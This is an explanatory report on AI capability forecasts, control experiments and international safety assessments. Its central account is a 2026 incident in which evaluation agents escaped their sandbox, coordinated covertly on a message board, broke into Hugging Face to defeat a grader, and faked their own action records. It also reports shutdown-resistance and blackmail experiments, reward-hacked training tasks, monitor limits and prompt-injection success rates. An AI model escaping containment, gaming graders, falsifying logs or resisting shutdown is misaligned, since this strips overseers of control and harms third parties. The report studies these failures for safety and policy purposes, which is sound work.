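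By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. When METR added the Mythos preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few results can greatly change the estimate. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because someone has to complete them first to measure how long they take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimates for the others.

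On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence that models are improving rapidly and that their improvement is becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

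Models did much worse when a task required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion because deciding which research to pursue takes judgement, and no program can check the answer.

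*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizon with figures on real work inside AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's allowance for faulty tasks and tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

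Part of this gap comes from how long METR's human testers took. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a gap of only three or four times. His stronger point is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. With a doubling time of four months, even a hundredfold gap delays a milestone by only a little over two years, but slower growth adds to the delay with every remaining doubling.

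### The choice of trend

In 2025 METR's researchers found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. At that rate, a time horizon of 16 hours would grow to 128 hours in a year, a little over three working weeks. If it doubled every seven months, it would grow to about 52 hours.

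*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes how this choice affected one forecast. The best model at the time could do five-hour tasks, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster allowed for a faster trend and predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Anthropic's next model, released two and a half months after the previous one, could do tasks of about 12 hours. The working week reported in November is close to the top of the forecaster's range, although METR measured it on different tasks.

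The data can't show how long a trend will last. METR found that an exponential curve fitted results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. But an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, also looks exponential in its early stages. According to METR, small changes in the early data produce very different estimates of where such a curve would level off.

The trend could also speed up if AI helps to build better AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for evidence of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports their central estimate that progress is about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They think AI itself probably accounts for most of the increase. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

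The finding shortened many forecasts, but outsiders can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when spending does, whereas it may keep accelerating if METR is right. Another year or two of data might settle this, but governments may have to act before then.

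### Can probabilities of catastrophe guide policy?

Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check than forecasts of progress. In the same Mother Jones article, Paul Christiano, now an OpenAI board member but speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The article calls a government overthrow by May an outlier prediction even among people who worry about such risks.

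Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory describes how AI would cause human extinction. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, even when they express it as a number.

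No one can check whether people are good at estimating the probability of extinction. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 1,000 days, we can check whether it rained on about 100 of them, but there will never be 1,000 cases against which to check a 10% chance of extinction. A good record on other questions is weak evidence of skill at this one, since even the short-range forecasts in Epoch's survey couldn't distinguish between people with very different long-term views.

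A common reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and their decisions imply an estimate even if they refuse to give one. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cause $10 trillion of damage. If the chance of the disaster is *p*, the expected benefit is ½ × *p* × $10 trillion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.2%. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the measure because of its cost is acting as if *p* were below 0.2%.

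This reply shows that a government often doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk. If credible estimates run from 1% to 20%, the measure is worth adopting across that range. The calculation is less helpful when estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, or when nobody knows whether the measure would halve the risk.

The calculation breaks down when the loss is treated as practically infinite, as some people treat extinction. The probability needed to justify acting then falls to almost zero, and the calculation appears to justify any measure, including those that would create other dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism is most persuasive in such cases, because the result depends on a number that nobody can check. It is less persuasive as a reason to ignore rough ranges, which governments already use to prepare for wars and pandemics whose probability they can't reliably estimate.

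### Dates, ranges and triggers

Some policies depend on knowing when superintelligence will arrive, such as a five-year programme of secure computing centres and inspections that a government plans to finish just before then. Forecasts offer little basis for such a plan. The median expert on FRI's panel expects general AI in 2050, while Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a 23-year gap.

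Other policies need only a range of dates. Training inspectors makes sense if there is a fair chance that they will be needed within ten years, and it won't be wasted if they are needed in fifteen. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi calls a plan bad if it needs more time than we would have if advanced AI arrived in 2027, or if it fails because nothing decisive happens that year. Incident reporting and better security at AI companies pass this test, because both are useful however fast AI progresses.

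A policy can also depend on a trigger, a measurable event that brings a rule into force. For example, a law could require outside inspection of any model whose 80% time horizon exceeds a set length. Regulators would not need to predict when a model will reach that length, but someone would have to measure the horizon. In early 2026, a trigger set above 16 hours would have relied on a test that was no longer reliable at that length. METR's public chart would also omit a powerful model that a company used only internally.

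Triggers still require some forecasting, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and must be ready by the time models can do 160-hour tasks. If the length of task they can do doubles every four months, work has to begin when it reaches 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, work can wait until about 49 hours. A cautious government would start at 20 hours and accept that it may pay for the safeguard too early, which is one side of the evidence dilemma. States that write triggers into an international agreement face the same choice and must also agree on who measures the models.

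## What do experiments and incidents show about control today?

AI models sometimes break clear instructions, both in experiments designed to provoke this and in companies' routine testing. How often they do so depends heavily on the task, the wording of the instructions and the safeguards around the model, so there is no single failure rate. People also missed several chances to step in during the best-documented case, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

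### Shutdown and blackmail in the laboratory

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 model prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also instructed it to allow itself to be shut down, it still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

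In another 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models as email agents at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when its reasoning called the situation real (55.1% of those runs) than when it called the situation a test (6.5%).

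In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, read human abilities into the animals and lacked a clear theory to test. They think studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, risk the same mistakes.

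This criticism applies to the shutdown experiment, in which models were told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which instruction came first. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and a colleague at Google DeepMind reran the experiment and told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority. The resistance disappeared, which suggests that the models had misunderstood their instructions and weren't trying to preserve themselves.

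Schlatter and colleagues then tested more models and versions of the instructions in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Some models interfered with the shutdown even when told not to, and the rate of interference reached 97% in some versions of the experiment. Ambiguity in the instructions therefore explains part of the behaviour but probably not all of it.

The blackmail study's results are harder to attribute to ambiguity, but its designers deliberately left the agent few other ways to avoid being replaced. A contrived test like this can show that a model is capable of blackmail, which is worth knowing before anyone gives it access to a company's email, but not how often it would do such a thing at work. To estimate that, researchers need cases in which nobody was trying to provoke the behaviour.

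### The task OpenAI set

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had not planned to test whether they would obey rules. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a target program through one specified flaw and retrieves a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

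Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw offered no way to reach the flag. The benchmark's designers put the share at roughly 30–40%, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. A task in this group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task outside it.

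### From a note to an attack

The agents began leaving each other messages during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on online documents tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software. On 12 May, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents found such notes and started adding their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed the messages and some of the forbidden access.

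In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the service offline. OpenAI investigated, found the break-in, rebuilt the service with some fixes and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood that agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

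On 8 July, agents found a new way to exchange messages. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible started what became the main message board by asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages and worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking the target.

The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their records and reject any flag obtained by other means. They spent the following days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

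METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents divided up many of these and passed them on. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn about the grader. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically.

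The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the grader worked. They obtained working login credentials on 10 July and broke into the company's internal systems the next day. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack. OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process data for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

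These participation rates apply only to agents that had found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never posted there. But the few that did were enough to cause a serious breach, because each could use what the others had discovered.

### How people found and stopped the agents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, connected several signals that pointed to a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, though the company could not identify the model behind it. The company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

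Its investigators wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on their own computers. With AI help, the team finished in hours what would usually take days.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at about the same time. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them but couldn't identify it. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. The attack therefore shrank partly for a reason nobody has explained, while nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening.

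OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents had gained extensive control over part of the infrastructure. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

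OpenAI's shutdown took nine days. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down all work using the family of research models involved. It ended training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. People regained control, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI began the shutdown. The UN Scientific Panel adds that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

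### What the agents wrote while they did it

METR and Redwood had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with more safeguards.

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, calling it manipulation, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea.

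METR also searched the records for agents that had considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to report. OpenAI could fix at least the second problem by giving every agent a way to contact a person.

The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. The agents' reasoning for this almost always concerned the automated grader and rarely people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a method that fools a grader could also mislead a person who reads the same record.

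The organisations differ on why the agents attacked. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI also describes agents that were looking for solutions online. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the grader and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records.

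The difference matters for safety because guarding the answer key better would hinder an agent that tries to copy answers, but not one that tries to corrupt the grading itself, which is closer to reward tampering.

METR's investigators describe the weaknesses of their evidence at length. They had six days on site and far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully. OpenAI also chose the period they could study and had the right to redact their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

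### Did security fail, or did training go wrong?

IANS, a security advisory firm, emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The timeline supports both accounts. OpenAI staff saw forbidden internet access in May, an alert in June led them to the right evaluation, and a break-in in early July delayed the hacking tests by only a few days.

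The design of the test environment made matters worse. Many agents shared one login for the software service, and that service was one of the few routes out of their sealed environments. Once agents compromised it, they could communicate and reach the internet, so several safeguards failed together. OpenAI now says each safeguard has to work independently of the others.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they were looking for a way out or why they carried on after writing that they shouldn't. OpenAI searched its training records for an answer and found that it had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour.

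In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and also succeeded. In both cases, the agent's score went up because it had bypassed a restriction.

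OpenAI then measured such behaviour over part of a training run that had contributed to the main model. Agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the agents carried this habit over to channels they improvised. In the July evaluation, agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board.

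This is good evidence that training contributed, but all of it comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover the behaviour's origins in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Unless they can do this, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from the rewards and how much from the model becoming more capable.

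It is also unclear whether "unwanted goals" accurately describes what training produced. A learned habit of getting around obstacles to pass a task would explain most of what the agents did. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR didn't examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

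The agents that gave up their own chances for the group don't fit this explanation as well. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to run an experiment that will end its task and help strangers. Many of these agents believed that their score was already lost, so they saw little to lose. But one agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after others pressed it to. Its training in teamwork may explain this, but METR could not check.

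One way to separate the two explanations is to test the same model in different surroundings. OpenAI did something similar after the incident by rerunning ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software that its customers' agents normally have. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. If the models had a fixed goal of breaking out, different instructions should have made less difference, unless the models recognised the new test and behaved better because of it.

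Both explanations are partly true. Training seems to have made the agents more likely to search for gaps, and weak security left gaps for them to find. The evidence for the security failure is stronger, because OpenAI admits it received the dated alerts. But a company that only repairs its test environment will still have models that look for other gaps.

### How much can developers reduce the failures?

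Training can also reduce rule-breaking. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some of the improvement may not carry over to real use, because the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that recognising a test itself reduced covert actions.

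As a further safeguard, developers can have another model review an agent's actions. OpenAI offers customers a reviewer that checks risky steps before the agent takes them. When OpenAI applied it to some of the July records, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

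These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what had happened. A monitor that catches the July attack in hindsight may miss a different kind of attack. Monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write down their intentions. The July agents reasoned very openly, even about deceiving the grader. OpenAI says it tries to avoid training on that reasoning, which may be one reason they were so open.

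Even a hundredfold reduction in failures may leave too many when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. In July, one agent's success gave hundreds of others a method they could copy. Keeping agents from communicating without permission may therefore matter as much as making each one better behaved. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

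People also have to act on what the monitors find. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. With such a rule in place, staff would probably have stopped the evaluation after the alert of 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

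## What do international scientific assessments conclude about control?

Five recent international assessments all conclude that methods for controlling AI systems are falling behind what those systems can do. They describe control as unsolved, but not as impossible. Many governments depend on such assessments because they can't judge the evidence themselves. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (1 July 2026), most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models.

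### Who wrote them, and what counts as agreement

A team of more than 30 people led by Yoshua Bengio wrote the International AI Safety Report of February 2026. The team took comments from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and from senior academics, companies and civil society groups. The writers had full discretion over the text, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. Nobody had to agree with all of it, and according to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. This makes it easier to reach clear judgements, but it also means that the governments behind the report haven't endorsed its conclusions about control.

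The 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Their mandate is to document scientific agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. A sentence about control can therefore stay in the report even if several members reject it, and readers can't tell which sentences those are. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa described a stricter standard, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on", according to a UN transcript made by speech recognition. She also said that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, and that negotiation moved it towards the centre rather than towards the most alarming claims.

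The same Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", which it may still revise. A separate body, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, issued *AI Deception*, a brief on systems that mislead people about what those systems know, intend or can do. *AI Deception* recommends specific kinds of action.

Singapore convened researchers in May 2026 to agree on which AI safety problems most need study. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, who took part as individuals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports a high level of agreement on research priorities. Agreement on priorities is easier to reach than agreement on the size of a risk, because two researchers can both want better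 ways to shut down agents even if one expects a disaster and the other thinks it very unlikely.

The overlap extends beyond the Safety Report and the UN Panel. Bengio also sits on the Singapore steering committee, and he is the lead author of two of the seven works that the Scientific Advisory Board recommends as further reading. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on the Safety Report before leading the writing in Singapore, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points on governance. The five assessments are therefore far from independent. The agreement in Singapore may be the most informative, because some contributors work for companies that would lose money if governments restricted their products.

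### What they found

| Assessment | Finding on control | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February | Current methods reduce failures, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. Current systems can't yet escape all control. | Firm about current systems, but slower, steady and much faster progress to 2030 are all plausible |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July | Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. | No probability |
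| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, September | Stopping the July agents doesn't show that people could control more capable ones. | Explicitly gives no probability or date |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Deceptive systems could weaken human oversight and lead to loss of control. | Expects the risk to grow with capability |
| Casper and Mindermann, July | Behaviour that undermines control already hampers safety testing and is an early warning of loss of control. | High agreement on what to research |

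The preliminary report discusses control in several sections. Section 3.4 lists loss of control among the main risks from AI whose behaviour diverges from human goals. In that section, the Panel describes three problems as unsolved: ensuring that agents behave as intended, don't deceive evaluators, and remain controllable as their abilities grow.

The same section warns that alignment failures and security weaknesses make each other worse. People can also lose control of an agent through a security weakness alone, because a hijacked agent pursues the attacker's goal even if it has no misaligned goal of its own. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that programming agents would read, and up to 84% of attempts got an agent to run malicious commands.

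In Section 3.7, on governance, the Panel writes that evaluators must examine the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users. A model that passes every test on its own may still behave badly when it has a command line and interacts with a thousand other agents. The Panel also finds that nobody has yet turned "human oversight" into a requirement that inspectors can measure. A company could claim to have oversight because an employee clicks "approve" 500 times a day without reading anything. A measurable rule might require staff to be able to stop any agent within a set number of minutes, and to prove it in regular drills.

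The wording varies even within the report. The executive summary says reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are "lacking", while section 3.7 calls them "underdeveloped". A minister who reads only the summary may conclude that no such methods exist. "Underdeveloped" allows for methods that work some of the time, which fits the experiments better.

It is also hard to tell how confident the Panel is, because its preliminary report has no fixed scale for expressing confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, has a scale on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The preliminary report does give examples of subjects on which the Panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effects on jobs and the environment. Loss of control is not among them, but the list is only illustrative,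 so the omission doesn't show that the Panel is confident about it.

### Stronger words outside the reports

People have often described the Panel's findings in stronger terms than the Panel used. The preliminary report states that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In the press release of 1 July from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Bengio said that science can't guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as its capabilities increase. This sounds more alarming but is hard to act on, because nobody can give such a guarantee for nuclear power or virus research either. The report does warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the same press release, Ressa went further and called the risks "to our species" too high.

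Some press coverage blurred these differences. GDN Online presented the lack of a guarantee against catastrophe as a warning from the whole Panel. Rudaw reported that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, then quoted the narrower sentence about instructions. The two claims differ because an agent that opens a file after its owner told it not to has violated an instruction, but the owner can still switch it off.

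The UN's own publicity also overstates the finding. The central warning on the preliminary report's web page is that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities. The report finds that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace", which doesn't rule out their catching up.

In September, according to the UN's summary of the brief, the end of the July incident didn't demonstrate that people will retain control over more capable agents, whereas according to the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, it was no assurance that people can reliably control agents "today". The release also described the traditional model of safeguarding as one that "is unravelling", a phrase that soon reached the headlines but isn't in the summary. The summary's weaker claim is easier to defend, because people did stop the July agents, though only after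 OpenAI had missed several chances, and nobody has yet tried to stop a much more capable group.

### The evidence dilemma

The preliminary report describes the evidence dilemma as a choice between deciding now with too little science and waiting for evidence that may come too late. David Collingridge described an older form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. A town can easily restrict cars before it builds suburbs reachable only by car, but few residents see a reason to at that stage.

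Collingridge's dilemma arises because society comes to depend on a technology. AI also changes while researchers are studying it. The data in the preliminary report run to May 2026, and the next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the Panel cites, agents will be able to complete tasks three to eight times longer by the end of that year. The Panel can publish briefs between annual reports, and its September brief came out about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

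Some decisions about AI are also impossible to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards.

Collingridge proposed relying less on forecasting and keeping technologies easy to correct. For AI, this might mean offering a new model through the developer's servers for a time before publishing its weights. The drawback is that outsiders would have to wait to inspect the model or adapt it to their own languages, two benefits of open models that the Panel emphasises.

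UN officials have used the dilemma to argue for acting quickly. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait" when he launched the preliminary report. But the dilemma alone doesn't justify acting early, which has drawbacks too. Another response is to get the evidence sooner. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and discusses more realistic tests, methods for examining a model's internal activity, and monitoring of systems after their release, though none of these establishes how much evidence a government needs before acting.

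### Three conditions for loss of control

In the press release for the September brief, Bengio says people could lose control of an AI system if it has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue that goal, and is in an environment that lets it do so. He says researchers had long warned of this combination, and that this summer it arose in a real system instead of a laboratory. The agents were trying to defeat a grader, knew how to break into computers, and could get out of their test environment through a shared software service.

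The conditions are useful because blocking any one of them closes this route. Developers can work on a model's goals through training, decide not to give it a dangerous capability, or secure the environment in which it runs. The probability that all three occur together is

P(goal) × P(capability, given the goal) × P(environment, given both).

If these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for some system, the result is 0.01, or 1%. If a more capable successor raises the second number to 1, the result is 5%. But the third number will probably rise too, because a more capable agent can find gaps in a system that its predecessor missed. If it rises to 0.4, the result is 20%. These figures are invented, but there is some support for the link between the conditions. The Panel finds that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do.

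The three conditions describe only one route to loss of control. A hijacked agent or an ordinary malfunction in a system with broad permissions can cause it without a misaligned goal. Even when all three conditions are present, people may regain control, as they did in July.

The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. According to the press release, the Panel doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. That reasoning is sound, because the lack of an estimate doesn't mean the risk is low, but the brief doesn't support a claim that disaster is likely either.

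### Disagreements, gaps and critics

The assessments differ on how much of the problem comes from missing science. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The UN Panel's press release also mentions neglected security practices, but it calls the concern that training can give agents goals of their own "more insidious and grave." Both may be right, since better use of known methods would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face but might not be enough against more capable agents.

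The two assessments also define deception differently. The Scientific Advisory Board's definition includes a system flattering users when it knows they are wrong. The Panel lists this behavior under sycophancy, separately from deception, in section 3.4 of the preliminary report. Evidence that chatbots flatter people is therefore evidence of deception under the Board's definition, but not necessarily under the Panel's. Such flattery is weak evidence that a system would hide a dangerous ability from its testers.

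Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of research on AI scheming also applies to the assessments. The preliminary report tells governments that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down. It does not mention that clearer instructions removed the resistance in one rerun of the experiment. The Panel's statement is still true, because other versions of the experiment produced resistance, but this context would have helped readers judge how much the finding matters.

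The September brief relies on METR's investigation, wider research, and disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face. Its evidence on how training shaped the July agents therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which Tucker and colleagues think the brief treats too leniently.

Others want the assessments to cover a wider range of risks. At a February session on the Safety Report, Alondra Nelson, one of its senior advisers, drew attention to gradual harms such as manipulation and weaker social cohesion, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The report had just narrowed its scope, dropping bias, privacy and environmental damage but keeping chapters on jobs and human autonomy. The UN Panel covers far more subjects, which leaves it less room to discuss control.

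The General Assembly resolution that created the Panel limits the Panel's work to the non-military domain. The Panel's findings on control therefore exclude weapons, where a failure could do great damage and governments have the most reason to keep incidents secret.

The Panel's mandate also rules out recommendations. At the July launch, a reporter asked why it hadn't proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. The preliminary report still comes close to making recommendations in places, stating that agentic AI "demands action" and calling a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option". UN News (2026) went a little further, summarising the report as finding that stronger independent evaluation and common standards "are needed".

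In February, Bengio had suggested a middle way, according to Digital Watch, in which scientists would set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing among them. The September brief partly does this by reviewing safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options. The finding that control is unsolved could lead one government to restrict AI agents, another to pay for more research, and a third to accept the risk for the benefits. A government that cites the Panel to support one of these policies adds its own judgement.

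## Why would limits on control create duties for international bodies?

The case for having an international body deal with the limits of AI control has to explain what states can't do alone, because governments already manage other risks that they can't eliminate. They license surgeons and inspect bridges, for example, although operations and bridges sometimes fail. The usual explanations are that harm crosses borders, that states compete, that international law requires precaution, that no state sees enough incidents on its own, and that many countries bear risks they can't assess.

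An international body has legal duties only if states have given it a task, usually in a treaty or a UN resolution. Most of these arguments are therefore about what states should do, such as creating a new body or giving an existing one more work. Only those who argue from precaution claim that a legal duty already exists, and that duty would fall on states.

### Harm that crosses borders

An AI system in one country can harm people in another. The first country's government has little reason to count that harm when it sets its safety rules, so its rules will probably be too loose. Rules shared across countries could correct this. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents expected damage of $6 million at home and $30 million abroad. The world would gain from the safeguard, but a government that counts only damage at home would reject it.

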